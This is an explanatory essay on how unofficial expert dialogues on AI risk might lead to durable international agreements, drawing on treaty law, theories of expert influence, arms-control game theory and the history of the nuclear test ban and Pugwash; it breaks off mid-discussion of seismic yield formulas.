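# How unofficial expert meetings on AI risk could lead to lasting binding agreements, and what past cases show

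## Unofficial meetings, political commitments and treaties

In the summer of 2026, American and Chinese specialists met several times in Shanghai and Beijing to discuss artificial intelligence. None of them had authority to commit a government, but Samm Sacks, an American expert on Chinese technology who took part, found the talks "very substantive", according to KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*. The news story appeared the week before the two presidents were due to meet in Washington that September.

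Diplomats call unofficial expert meetings track two diplomacy. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War began to meet in 1957, at the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons, and later meetings have covered subjects from disarmament to climate change. Organisers of meetings on AI usually want more than conversation. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) suggests that the meetings could be steps towards international institutions, such as an AI counterpart to the IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate science. For a private conversation to lead to a rule that governments keep, officials have to hear of an idea and adopt it, rival governments have to agree on a text, and the arrangement has to survive changes of leadership and technology.

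### Track one, track 1.5 and track two

Track one is official diplomacy, in which people with authority to speak for their governments meet, negotiate and sometimes sign agreements. Track two brings together experts, former officials and other private individuals from different countries, with no government participation. In track 1.5, serving officials meet with outside experts but speak in a personal capacity. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) defines the tracks this way and adds that neither track 1.5 nor track two carries the weight of a meeting between governments.

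Joseph Montville, the American diplomat who coined the term "track two", defined it in print in 1981 as "unofficial, non-structured interaction" that appeals to good will and reasonableness. In 1987 he defined it more carefully as a process that assists official leaders by exploring possible solutions out of public view, and he insisted that it was no substitute for relations between governments. *Track Two Diplomacy*, his 2006 essay, presents both definitions.

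John Burton, a former senior Australian diplomat, was using this method in the early 1960s, before it had its current name. He thought it useless to invite officials to his workshops, because they would defend fixed positions. CIPS's *Track Two Diplomacy at Sixty* recounts that he wanted "influentials", people close to power who did not make the decisions themselves, knew official policy without having to follow it, and could carry new ideas back. Burton used the method on a border dispute between Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore. The people around today's US-China talks fit his description fairly well. They include Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, and Sarah Beran, once the top China official on the National Security Council.

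Inviting serving officials involves a trade-off. Officials who attend learn at first hand how the other side sees their policies, and they can try out a proposal before it enters the policy process. Without them, people may talk more openly, which USIP's specialists think sometimes gives a better chance of getting past an impasse. Even without officials, a "track two" meeting may be less unofficial than the label suggests, because a professor may arrive with something close to instructions from a ministry.

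### Who pays, what stays private, and why participants report back

Think tanks and universities run many of these meetings. Foundations commonly pay for them, and governments sometimes do. In 2005, the Carnegie Corporation of New York, one of the largest American grant makers in international peace and security, ran a cover story on track two in its magazine, which Montville took as a sign of the field's standing. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank that runs its own talks with China, told KPBS that the meetings need some support from both governments to work.

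Unofficial meetings are normally closed to the public. Many organisers apply the Chatham House Rule, under which people may use what they heard but may not reveal who said it or who else was there. According to Sacks, this allows participants to be candid about sensitive matters, and they need not reach a consensus that would become public.

This privacy protects the talks from publicity, but it seldom keeps participants' own governments uninformed. USIP advises private participants to share what they learned with officials, and officials to take it back to their agencies, because the talks do the most good when they have some connection to formal policy. Practitioners use the term "transfer" for the movement of ideas, information or people from unofficial talks into official policy or negotiation. Transfer typically happens through a confidential briefing, but it can also happen through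 memos, speeches, newspaper articles or a participant who later takes a government job.

Some governments have complained that unofficial dialogues overstepped their bounds and intruded on policy-making, as Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015) reports. Dialogues on AI also raise concerns about leaks. Guest and Williams distinguish between spreading know-how for building systems with offensive or dual-use capabilities and unintentionally disclosing how capable a country's systems already are. Their example of the first is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that makes a model easier to steer. This lowers some safety risks but also makes the model more useful to whoever owns it, including a rival. They therefore recommend topics that reveal little, such as how developers should assess risks before releasing a model, or which "red lines" nobody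 should cross.

### Political commitments and binding agreements

If governments agree on ideas from unofficial meetings, they still have to choose between a binding agreement and a political commitment. A binding agreement creates obligations under international law for the states that have consented to it, while a political commitment, such as a typical summit declaration, is a promise without that legal force.

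The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the main source of rules on binding agreements, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. A document's status depends on whether the states meant to create legal rights and duties. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* therefore classifies the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong as a treaty, but the 1992 Rio Declaration as only a statement of aspirations. American regulations in the eCFR, the online federal code, also exclude documents that have political or moral weight but no intended legal force, such as the Helsinki Final Act, the 1975 East-West declaration on security and cooperation in Europe.

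Drafters use wording to show whether they intend a text to be binding. The US State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* advises negotiators who want a non-binding political text to use "should" or "intend to" instead of "shall", "agree" or "undertake", and "participants" instead of "parties". Such a document should also "come into operation" rather than "enter into force", the phrase used for treaties. The guidance warns that the United States considers some of its memoranda of understanding binding, despite their name.

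It can still be hard to tell whether an agreement is binding. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that works on codifying international law, took up the question again in 2026. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, presented draft text under which an express statement that an agreement is not binding is "normally sufficient" to show intention. Such a statement is not conclusive, since other clauses may contradict it, and the drafters disagreed over whether it should even create a presumption. Where the text is silent, lawyers have to weigh all the indications case by case. Governments sometimes prefer to leave an agreement's status unclear. *Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements* notes that observers drew conflicting conclusions about the status of the Cairo, Yalta and Potsdam agreements of the Second World War, and finds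 "calculated ambiguity".

No world police force enforces binding international agreements, but Oona Hathaway points out in *Nonbinding International Agreements* that breaking one can still damage a state's reputation and lead the other parties to retaliate in kind. Some states also want their courts to be able to apply the agreement, or want to signal that they are serious. Political commitments are attractive mostly because they are quick to make. Leaders can announce one at a summit without waiting for a legislature, but their successors can drop it just as quickly.

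### Signature, ratification, entry into force and withdrawal

After negotiators adopt a treaty text, states sign it. For some routine agreements, a signature is enough to bind a state. Important treaties usually also require ratification, so signing shows that a state is willing to continue the process but does not yet bind it to the treaty's terms. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, however, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it will not become a party.

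Ratification is the international act by which a state consents to be bound by a treaty. The interval after signature gives governments time to win approval at home and pass any laws they need. In the United States, the Constitution requires the consent of two thirds of the senators present (Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith, 2020, *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements*). The president, not the Senate, then ratifies the treaty. Presidents also conclude executive agreements, which do not go to the Senate as treaties but can still bind the country internationally. American lawyers therefore use "treaty" more narrowly than international lawyers do. An agreement of either kind enters into force for the United States only after the president has formally consented and any domestic and international requirements have been met (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

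A treaty becomes law for its parties when it enters into force. Treaties with many members usually require a set number of ratifications first, and some also require the consent of a particular group of states, so any state in that group can hold up all the others. Diplomats adopted the Vienna Convention in May 1969, but it did not enter into force until January 1980. States can start sooner with a framework convention, which sets aims and institutions and leaves specific duties to later agreements, usually called protocols.

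Leaving a treaty is also a legal step, and many treaties contain a withdrawal clause with a notice period. If a treaty has no such clause, the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and the state must give at least twelve months' notice. A state that leaves a multilateral treaty stops being bound on the date its withdrawal takes effect, but the remaining parties stay bound to one another.

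### A path in five steps

Put together, the hope behind unofficial AI meetings is a path of five steps:

1. Unofficial meeting: experts from rival countries work out a proposal, or at least a shared view of a danger.
2. Transfer to officials.
3. Official talks between the governments.
4. Political commitment or treaty.
5. Standing institution, with rules, staff and money.

Consolidation is the change from scattered meetings and statements to a standing arrangement of that last kind.

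Few cases follow the listed steps in order. The 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization come close for the first four, since a Norwegian scholar's unofficial initiative turned into official negotiation and ended with a handshake on the White House lawn. Montville calls Oslo probably the most famous success of track two, but concedes that many people think the accords ultimately failed.

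Governments can also start the process themselves, sometimes by taking ideas to unofficial meetings and then back into formal channels. When direct talks between the American and Chinese militaries broke off after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, the Biden administration used track two meetings to suggest ways the talks might resume. Beran, who was in government at the time, told KPBS that officials then took the subject back into formal channels, and the two presidents agreed in 2023 to restart the military dialogue. In other cases, governments open talks without holding expert meetings first, or set up an institution that then drafts the treaty.

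### Binding is not the same as durable

A treaty can be in force and ignored. The Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which states renounced war as an instrument of national policy, took effect in 1929. Germany, Italy and Japan were parties to it, and all three had gone to war by the end of the 1930s. States can also coordinate through rules that are not legally binding. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of states that export nuclear materials and equipment, has used such guidelines to coordinate its members' export controls since the 1970s.

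So whether an arrangement lapses, meaning that it ends in fact, is a separate question from whether it was ever binding. It can happen in several ways:

- The treaty never enters into force. States concluded the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties between States and International Organizations* (1986) to extend treaty law to bodies such as the United Nations, and it has not taken effect.
- It expires on a date fixed in the text, and the parties do not renew it.
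- One or more parties withdraw. A multilateral treaty does not end merely because membership falls below the number once needed for entry into force, but it may be worth little if the state that mattered most has gone.
- All the parties agree to end it, or replace it with a later treaty on the same subject. Replacement may of course leave cooperation stronger than before.
- A party commits a material breach, which means that it repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to its purpose. In a treaty between two states, the other may then terminate or suspend. With many parties the rules are tighter, although any of them may suspend the treaty for itself if the breach radically changes everyone's position.
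- Circumstances change fundamentally. The Vienna Convention makes this a narrow exit: the parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the duties still to come.
- The arrangement falls into disuse. Meetings stop, money runs out, and governments no longer act on the text. Political commitments are especially prone to this, because a government can abandon one without giving notice.

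### Did the meetings make the difference?

Participants in unofficial talks often credit them with later agreements. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, and not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and Shanahan told KPBS that this "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue" at the track two level. His claim implies that the presidents would not have agreed without that dialogue, which nobody could observe.

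Historians and political scientists test such claims by process tracing, which checks each link of the supposed chain in one case against records. For the nuclear statement, a researcher would want evidence that participants discussed this rule, that they briefed officials who had not already adopted it, that the proposal then appeared in government papers, and that negotiators drew on those papers. A missing link weakens the claim, and a complete chain makes it much stronger. Even then, officials might have reached the same idea through their own staff a few months later. The meetings and the agreement may also share a cause, since two governments that want better relations are more likely both to tolerate unofficial meetings and to sign agreements. All of this is harder to check because confidentiality keeps much of the record closed, so researchers depend on participants, who have some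 interest in believing that their meetings mattered.

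## Theories of how expert talks reach governments and why agreements last

Much of the record is closed, so a researcher has to know what influence would look like before searching for it. Political scientists have several theories of how experts influence governments, and an older school of thought holds that experts hardly matter. Other scholars, mostly working separately, have studied why governments choose strict or loose rules when they reach an agreement, and why some agreements last.

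### Epistemic communities

The idea of an epistemic community became well known through a 1992 special issue of the journal *International Organization*. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the article that opens it, defined such a community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. The members can come from any discipline, but they share four things:

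- values that give them a reason to act;
- beliefs about what causes the problem, and so about which policies would help;
- standards for judging evidence in their field;
- a common policy project, presumably because they think people will be better off for it.

This definition of an epistemic community excludes eminent people who meet regularly but disagree about whether a danger is real or what would reduce it. It also excludes campaign groups that share values but not a view of causes, and professions whose members agree about causes but want quite different policies.

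The theory starts from officials' uncertainty. When the ozone layer is being damaged, for example, they may not understand the process well enough to know what their own country should want. They need someone to explain how the process works and what each course of action would probably lead to. Raw data and guesses about a rival's intentions won't help them. Often they notice this need only after a shock, such as a disaster or a scientific finding reported in the newspapers. A shock also disrupts ordinary politics, because leaders can no longer tell who their allies are or which strategy will keep them in power.

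At that point leaders may turn to specialists, who can show them who would win and lose from a policy, draft the policy, or narrow the choice by showing that some options will not work. Officials in one state may then influence other governments. Haas makes the fairly bold claim that if the experts also gain power in ministries and international secretariats, their influence will become institutional, and cooperation may then persist even when the distribution of power among states is no longer enough to produce it.

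He concedes to sceptics that leaders sometimes consult experts to justify a policy they already want, and to have someone to blame if it fails. He also accepts that when the evidence is ambiguous and the experts split into factions, politics tends to decide the matter. Earlier research on American science policy and regulation found that scientists had only slight and passing influence. In the special issue itself, John Ikenberry's study of the Anglo-American economic settlement after the Second World War suggests that experts could agree only in areas away from the main political fights.

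The contributors tried to separate the experts' influence from other causes by comparing policymakers' beliefs over time within a country, and between countries with and without active expert communities. This design is sensible, but countries with active experts may differ from the others in further ways that affect policy. The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most research had continued to focus on groups of scientists and on single cases. Such studies can show how experts succeeded, but they give little idea of how often a united group of experts fails to influence policy.

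### How arms control became an official idea

Nuclear arms control is the case in the special issue closest to AI diplomacy. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) argued that an American epistemic community played a key role in creating both the idea and the practice of arms control. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so leaders relied on strategists' and scientists' theories and abstract models to understand what such a war would be like and how to control one. The experts' central idea was that two enemies could share an interest in avoiding a war neither wanted, and that limits on particular weapons might serve this interest even if the rivalry continued.

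In Adler's account, American experts developed these ideas among themselves and persuaded their government to use them as its basis for negotiation. Contacts across the border mattered mainly because they carried the ideas to the Soviet Union, and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences eventually incorporated them. This differs slightly from the five-step path, which begins with experts from rival countries working out a proposal together.

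He also describes the American community as several factions that had common ground against shared opponents. If that is right, experts can be effective with much less unity than the formal definition suggests. But the theory also becomes harder to test, because researchers must decide how much disagreement a group can contain before it stops being a community.

### Closed states and the leader's ear

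In *The paradox of state strength* (1995), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista found that a transnational community of disarmament supporters had considerable success in influencing Soviet security policy in the 1980s, including on nuclear testing and missile defence. Theorists in the 1970s had expected outsiders to influence democracies, and mostly on subjects other than security. Evangelista notes in his chapter *Transnational relations, domestic structures, and security policy in the USSR and Russia* (1995) that, on this view, the secretive, centralised Soviet regime was among the least likely to let outsiders shape its policy.

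He attributes this to the structure of the state. In a centralised state, a scientist who cannot reach the leadership has no independent parliament or free press to turn to. But if the scientist wins over the leader, few others can block the policy, and it can change quickly. In a decentralised state, many officials and legislators are willing to hear experts, but they are also willing to hear the experts' opponents. The experts therefore have to build a coalition, which takes time, and they may have to compromise.

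The most useful evidence for this comes from the years after 1989. As Soviet institutions changed, transnational activists became freer to promote their policies but less effective in getting them carried out. Comparing one country with itself over time removes many of the differences that would spoil a comparison between, say, the Soviet Union and the United States, but not all of them, because the Cold War was ending and the Soviet economy was failing in the same years. Eduard Shevardnadze, the former Soviet foreign minister, is quoted at the start of the chapter making a similar point from an insider's view, that orders from above work only on people who share the centre's interests or who obey and fear it.

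Closed states may also gain more from expert talks than open ones do. *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista's 1999 book based on Russian archives and interviews, concludes that transnational actors at times played a crucial role in encouraging moderate Soviet responses over hard-line ones, because they supplied information and ideas. Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises donors and has funded several US-China dialogues, draws on his work to argue that Soviet secrecy kept even basic figures on the military balance from the moderates, who relied on foreign contacts for them, and that this information eventually helped the moderates win policy debates under Mikhail Gorbachev.

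The Soviet participants, however, were not really private persons. Price (2003) points out in *Transnational Civil Society and Advocacy in World Politics*, a review of *Unarmed Forces* and several other books, that the state employed all Soviet scientists. State employment may have helped them reach officials, but it also let the state control who took part.

In *Transnational Actors and World Politics*, Risse (2002) summarises the more general version of the argument, that outsiders' impact depends on a country's domestic structures and on how far international institutions already regulate the setting. For centralised states, the theory must also explain when leaders listen. Otherwise, a researcher can attribute every success to access and every failure to the lack of it, and the theory can never be proved wrong. Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 mattered, but no organiser of scientific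 meetings could have arranged it. Organisers can, however, keep contacts going until politics changes, which Founders Pledge lists among the ways that dialogues may help.

Many organisers also justify meetings with intergroup contact theory, a psychological theory that people become less prejudiced when they spend time with members of another group. Founders Pledge cites a 2006 meta-analysis that found a modest average correlation of −0.215 between contact and prejudice. The theory grew out of research on racial prejudice in settings such as student housing. Founders Pledge does not rely on it because prejudice may not be what divides two states, and it is unclear how softer attitudes among a few participants would change a nation's attitudes.

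### The interest-based objection

Realists, who explain international politics mainly by states' power and interests, think these theories give experts too much credit. In their view, governments know well enough what they want. If restraint suits both sides, their diplomats will agree on a text, and if it doesn't, expert meetings won't change their minds. Governments also influence which experts get visas, who joins a delegation and whose report reaches a minister. They are most likely to tolerate unofficial talks when they are already considering a deal, so the talks can precede an agreement without causing it.

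Even a treaty that copied an expert proposal word for word would not prove that the experts influenced it. Many proposals circulate at any time, and governments can choose one that fits what they already intend to do. Usually, several possible deals would also leave both sides better off, and bargaining power may determine which one they choose.

Risse recounts that Robert Gilpin answered the transnational theories of the early 1970s by arguing that multinational corporations were an instrument of American power, not the reverse. The realist revival that followed ended claims that the state was losing its central place in world politics. Scholars became interested in transnational actors again partly because realism and other established theories had missed the trends that led to the end of the Cold War.

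Realists can also cite a later case, US-Russian nuclear cooperation in the 1990s. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a thesis on that cooperation, examines programmes that a network of scientists and strategists supported. Many showed promise and then faltered, and observers have often blamed high-level politics and changing national interests. If they are right, the network could not keep cooperation going once the governments wanted something else.

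Haas replies that leaders have not always formed an interest before experts advise them. A leader who does not know whether a weapon makes the country safer has no settled interest in keeping or banning it until someone explains what it does. This argument works for new and poorly understood dangers, but less well for negotiations in which each side has known for years which of the other's missiles it wants eliminated.

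A more modest reply is that expert talks can matter even if interests decide whether governments agree at all. Political scientists sometimes describe lobbying as a subsidy to legislators who are already sympathetic, because the lobbyist does research and drafting that the legislators have no time for. Founders Pledge applies the idea to unofficial talks and calls it "diplomatic subsidy". Busy diplomats may want an agreement and still fail to get one because nobody has solved a technical problem or drafted workable language. Experts who do that work could bring the agreement forward by years, or improve it, without changing what either government wants.

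The objection is therefore strong against the claim that meetings create the will to agree, but much weaker against the claim that they help willing governments agree sooner. It also becomes circular if researchers infer a state's interests from its decision to sign, because every state will then appear to have signed what its interests favoured. To test the objection, researchers need evidence of what the government wanted before the talks began.

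### Hard law and soft law

Governments that want an agreement must still choose its form. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal examine this choice and treat the hardness of law as a matter of degree along three dimensions. Obligation is how far the rules bind the parties. Precision is how exactly the rules specify what the parties must do. Delegation is how far the parties have authorized a court or other third party to interpret and apply the rules. Hard law is high on all three, and weakening any of them makes the law softer.

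A binding agreement can still be "soft" in other ways. A framework convention binds its parties but usually contains few precise obligations. The Cold War arms treaties between Washington and Moscow were binding and very precise, but they left disputes to the two governments rather than to a court.

Hard law is difficult to make. Lawyers have to anticipate what might go wrong, legislatures may have to approve the text, and each government gives up some control over its future decisions. Abbott and Snidal call this loss of control a "sovereignty cost" and expect it to be especially high where national security is at stake. In return, the parties get a more credible commitment, because breaking it has worse consequences, and an agreed way to handle later disputes. Soft law is quicker to make and easier to revise. It suits parties who cannot yet tell how a rule will affect them, and it lets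 eager and reluctant states agree on something while they learn. However, governments can more easily reinterpret or abandon promises made under soft law.

Hard law is therefore most useful where cooperation would bring large gains but each side could also gain a lot by cheating. Soft law makes more sense where the parties face a lot of uncertainty or guard their autonomy closely. Advanced AI seems to combine these conditions, because states would be strongly tempted to cheat, face great uncertainty and be very reluctant to give up autonomy. The theory explains why negotiators would find it difficult to choose between hard and soft law, but it doesn't show which they should choose.

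### Starting with a framework

A framework convention lets governments commit in stages. They first accept a general aim, regular meetings, a secretariat and some duty to share information. These commitments are easy to accept. The meetings produce data and working relationships, scientists narrow the uncertainty, and companies get used to the idea that regulation is coming. When enough governments are ready, they negotiate a protocol with specific duties, which they can tighten later. States followed this sequence on both ozone and climate, with very different results.

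Campaigners and scholars disagree about whether a weak treaty is a good start. In Price's summary, a weak treaty may establish a norm that grows stronger, or it may lead governments to believe they need not take international law seriously. He thinks the framework strategy, which starts with a weak treaty and strengthens it later, has often worked for environmental problems, but he adds that nobody really knows how often, or how well it would work elsewhere.

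Some of the supporting evidence comes from Ann Marie Clark's study of Amnesty International, one of the books Price reviews. It describes how campaigners used principles that governments had already accepted in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to press for more specific rules. Norms against extrajudicial killing emerged quickly once the issue was on the international agenda, because nobody had to debate the underlying standards again. Price calls attaching a new norm to an accepted one "grafting".

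It gives negotiators a reason to prefer a vague text to none. But he also points out that researchers have mostly studied successes, and that to confirm the benefit they would also have to study weak first steps that failed at the start or faded away. A framework also leads to specific duties only if something changes after governments sign it. If the main states still do not want such duties ten years later, they will have an institution that holds meetings but no specific duties.

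### High compliance and shallow promises

In the early 1990s, Abram and Antonia Chayes and other scholars argued that states keep most of their treaty obligations most of the time. They said that when states don't, it is usually because of ambiguous wording, a lack of capacity or the time it takes to adjust. They concluded that treaty bodies should mostly help and persuade states, and seldom punish them.

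George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They did not dispute that compliance was high, but argued that states choose what to sign and often sign treaties that require little of them. High compliance with such treaties does not show that enforcement is unnecessary, just as nearly every driver obeying a speed limit of 200 kilometres an hour would not show that traffic police are unnecessary.

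The depth of cooperation can be measured by how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A deeper agreement usually gives each side more to gain by cheating while the other complies, so it needs a stronger threat of punishment. Evidence that states keep shallow promises without enforcement therefore does not show that they would keep deep ones. By this argument, if duties under the framework strategy become more demanding over the years, penalties should have to grow with them.

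The main difficulty is measuring how deep a treaty is, because researchers have to estimate what governments would have done without it, which no one can observe. Unofficial meetings are hard to judge for the same reason. Still, we can learn very little about an agreement's value from its compliance rate alone.

### When inspection makes a state less safe

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that punishment requires evidence of cheating, and that in military matters the search for evidence can itself do harm. They set out to explain why rivals have hardly ever agreed to limit their arms, even though arming is expensive and they could in principle strike a bargain that reflects their relative strength and spend the money on something else.

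Coe and Vaynman argue that a trade-off between transparency and security can prevent arms agreements. An inspector who sees enough to confirm that a state is complying may also learn where its forces are, how it protects them and where it is weak, which makes the state easier to attack. Sometimes no level of openness can rule out cheating and still keep the inspected state safe. Both sides then arm, even though both would prefer a reliable agreement.

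They find this problem in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, in great-power competition between the world wars, and in the Cold War. They estimate that these cases account for almost 40 percent of all arming worldwide over the past two centuries. Rivals may also fail to agree for other reasons, such as a dispute over who is stronger.

The argument complicates the usual case for unofficial talks. Founders Pledge hopes that better information will slow the security dilemma, in which one state arms because it feels unsafe, its rival feels threatened and arms too, and both end up less safe. Information about intentions may well help, but detailed information about capabilities may be what an attacker needs. Guest and Williams's advice to choose topics that reveal little therefore also has a military rationale.

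### How quickly must the parties detect cheating?

Game theorists use the prisoner's dilemma to show why an agreement can fail even though both sides want it. Suppose two states have promised restraint. In each period, each gets R if both keep the promise and P if neither does. A state that cheats while the other complies gets T, where T > R > P. If there is only one period, each state does better by cheating, no matter what the other does.

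Repetition can change this, because a cheater may lose future cooperation. Let d, the discount factor, be the value today of one unit of benefit in the next period, so that a patient government has a d close to 1. Suppose that the other side discovers cheating after k periods and that cooperation then ends for good. A state that always complies receives

$$\frac{R}{1-d}$$

A state that starts cheating now gets T for k periods and P in every period afterwards:

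$$\frac{T(1-d^k)+d^kP}{1-d}$$

Complying is at least as good as cheating when

$$d^k \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

If T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. With a delay of six periods, 0.9⁶ is about 0.53, so the agreement holds. Complying is worth 30 and cheating about 28.7. With a delay of seven, 0.9⁷ is about 0.48 and cheating is worth about 30.9, so the agreement fails. If leaders are less patient, perhaps because they expect to lose office soon, and d falls to 0.8, the agreement survives a delay of at most three periods.

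The same arithmetic illustrates the argument about depth. Suppose a more ambitious agreement gives both sides more, raising R to 4, but also raises T to 8, because a cheater gains more when the other side has given up more. This agreement would be easier to break, because the threshold becomes 4/7, or about 0.57, and with d = 0.9 the longest delay it can survive drops from six periods to five.

Inspections can shorten the delay in detecting cheating, but Coe and Vaynman's trade-off means that they may not make the agreement last. If inspectors cut the delay from seven periods to five, but their presence costs each state one unit of security in every period until cooperation ends, the original payoffs fall to 2 per period for compliance and 4 for undetected cheating. The threshold rises to 2/3, and 0.9⁵ is about 0.59, so the agreement still fails. The inspectors would have to find cheating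 within three periods. If their presence cost two units, mutual restraint would be worth no more than having no agreement.

The model assumes that violations are always discovered on schedule, whereas real monitors miss some and raise false alarms. A side that ends cooperation at the first suspicion may destroy a sound agreement by mistake, while one that forgives too readily invites cheating. The model also treats the payoffs as fixed, but a technical breakthrough could raise T halfway through and undo an agreement that both sides had meant to keep.

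The condition is too optimistic for weapons that might give one side a lasting lead, because it assumes that the cheater's payoff falls back to P once the other side finds out. If a head start leaves the cheater with more than R from then on, cheating is the better choice however quickly the other side discovers it. The model also includes only two states and treats each as a single decision-maker.

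Even when the condition is met, states may not cooperate. If each expects the other to cheat, neither has a reason to begin. The model does not include experts, but the theories of transfer suggest how they might help. They could persuade leaders that the payoffs are not what they thought, as in Adler's account of nuclear strategy. They could also give each side some reason to expect restraint from the other, or invent a way to detect cheating sooner without revealing much else.

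### What the theories predict

Several of these theories fit the same well-known successes, but they differ on timing, failed cases, and what happens when power or technology shifts.

| What a researcher can check | One prediction | A competing prediction |
|---|---|---|
| When officials changed their position | After contact with experts, and earliest where a united expert community had access (Haas) | Before the talks, after a change in threats, costs or relative power (interest-based view) |
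| How policy changes in a centralised state | Little happens for years, then policy moves fast once experts reach the leader (Evangelista) | Policy follows the state's situation, whoever has the leader's ear (interest-based view) |
| What happens when power shifts after an agreement | Institutions that experts helped to build keep cooperation going (Haas) | The agreement weakens or ends once an important party no longer gains from it (interest-based view) |
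| How weak agreements develop | Duties tighten as knowledge and habits of cooperation grow (framework strategy) | They stay shallow, or deepen only with stronger enforcement (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom) |
| Which weapons states agree to limit | Those that outsiders can check without learning much else (Coe and Vaynman) | Any on which cheating comes to light quickly, even if inspections are intrusive (the detection-delay model without a security cost) |

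## Nuclear test bans, 1957 to the present

Supporters of AI dialogues sometimes cite the Pugwash conferences as a precedent. Gardels writes in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* that Pugwash "proved influential" in the 1963 test ban, the treaties on non-proliferation and missile defence, and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. He describes the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading Chinese and Western scientists, as a similarly urgent exchange. The test ban is a good case for checking his claim because the United States has declassified many of its papers on it, and because official scientists were working on the same technical problem in the same years, so we can compare what they and Pugwash achieved.

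### How Pugwash began

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell presented a manifesto in London that warned of the danger of nuclear war and called on scientists to meet to discuss it. Eleven people signed it, including Albert Einstein, who signed shortly before he died that April. Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist from Cleveland, offered to pay for a conference in his birthplace, the village of Pugwash in Nova Scotia. Twenty-two scientists met there in July 1957, including three from the Soviet Union.

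Several of Pugwash's founders had worked on the bomb, including Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who became its secretary-general. In *The Early Days of Pugwash*, Rotblat (2001) recalls that Britain began its research because scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. The Germans had practically abandoned their own project as early as 1942.

Eaton's friendliness towards Moscow soon embarrassed the scientists he funded. In September 1960 American newspapers reported that he said "his" conference would meet in Moscow because the State Department would not admit Chinese physicists. Sachse, in *Patronage Impossible*, calls this report the last straw.

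The Soviet participants had a more powerful patron in their own government. Their delegation to the ninth conference, in Cambridge in August 1962, included a general who wrote on military affairs and a man who had run the state atomic energy committee until the previous year. Brennan (1963), in *Personal Notes on the "Pugwash" Conferences on Science & World Affairs*, reports that the Soviet members of a planned joint journal on arms control wanted it published, but had to tell their colleagues that no Russian edition could circulate freely at home. He guessed that officials in Moscow did not want to print sensitive papers they could not edit. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who was also in Cambridge, recalls in *Pugwash 1962* that three days of free discussion were followed by a fourth of haggling over words, because the Russians wanted an agreed statement to circulate "at a high level within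 their government". Participants who had been amiable bargained hard once they felt they were speaking for their country.

### The Conference of Experts

Government scientists took up the test ban separately. Public alarm about fallout had grown since 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. By 1957, diplomats on both sides saw a ban as a manageable first step in arms control. American officials wanted a working control system before any political agreement, while Soviet officials wanted the ban first. President Eisenhower proposed that scientists settle the technical questions in advance. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had dismissed such talks as a delaying tactic and said experts could not solve political problems, but he accepted the proposal in May 1958.

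The American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, promised his experts "complete authority" to treat the matter as purely scientific. But Barth (1998) points out in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that the delegation reflected the political split in Washington, with one opponent of a ban, one moderate supporter and a "neutral" chairman.

Experts from four Western and four Eastern countries met in Geneva that July and August. They found underground explosions the hardest to detect, because the seismic waves from a small one look much like those from an earthquake. They also had measurements from only one underground explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test in 1957. Even so, they agreed that a "workable and effective" control system was feasible. Their plan called for 170 control posts in and around Eurasia and North America, according to *The Making of the Limited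 Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). These would detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton, and nine out of ten underground explosions as small as five kilotons. The experts did not settle who would staff the posts, or how the control organisation would decide that a suspicious event needed an on-site inspection.

On 22 August, the day after the experts finished, Eisenhower offered to halt American tests for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same, and formal negotiations opened on 31 October. The experts' findings passed easily into policy because the governments had commissioned the study and were waiting for the results.

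### New data and two interpretations

The United States held a last series of tests in October 1958, and five of the underground explosions produced useful seismic records. American seismologists concluded from these records that small explosions were considerably harder to identify than the Geneva experts had thought. Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the new data, but in November 1959 they sent scientists to discuss it.

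Barth followed the argument through the verbatim records. Both sides tried to relate an explosion's yield, Y (in kilotons), to its seismic magnitude, M. The Americans used all their readings and got

$$M = 3.65 + \log_{10} Y$$

The Soviet scientists left out the smaller explosions, recalculated some of the magnitudes, and got

$$M = 4.2 + \tfrac{2}{3}\log_{10} Y$$

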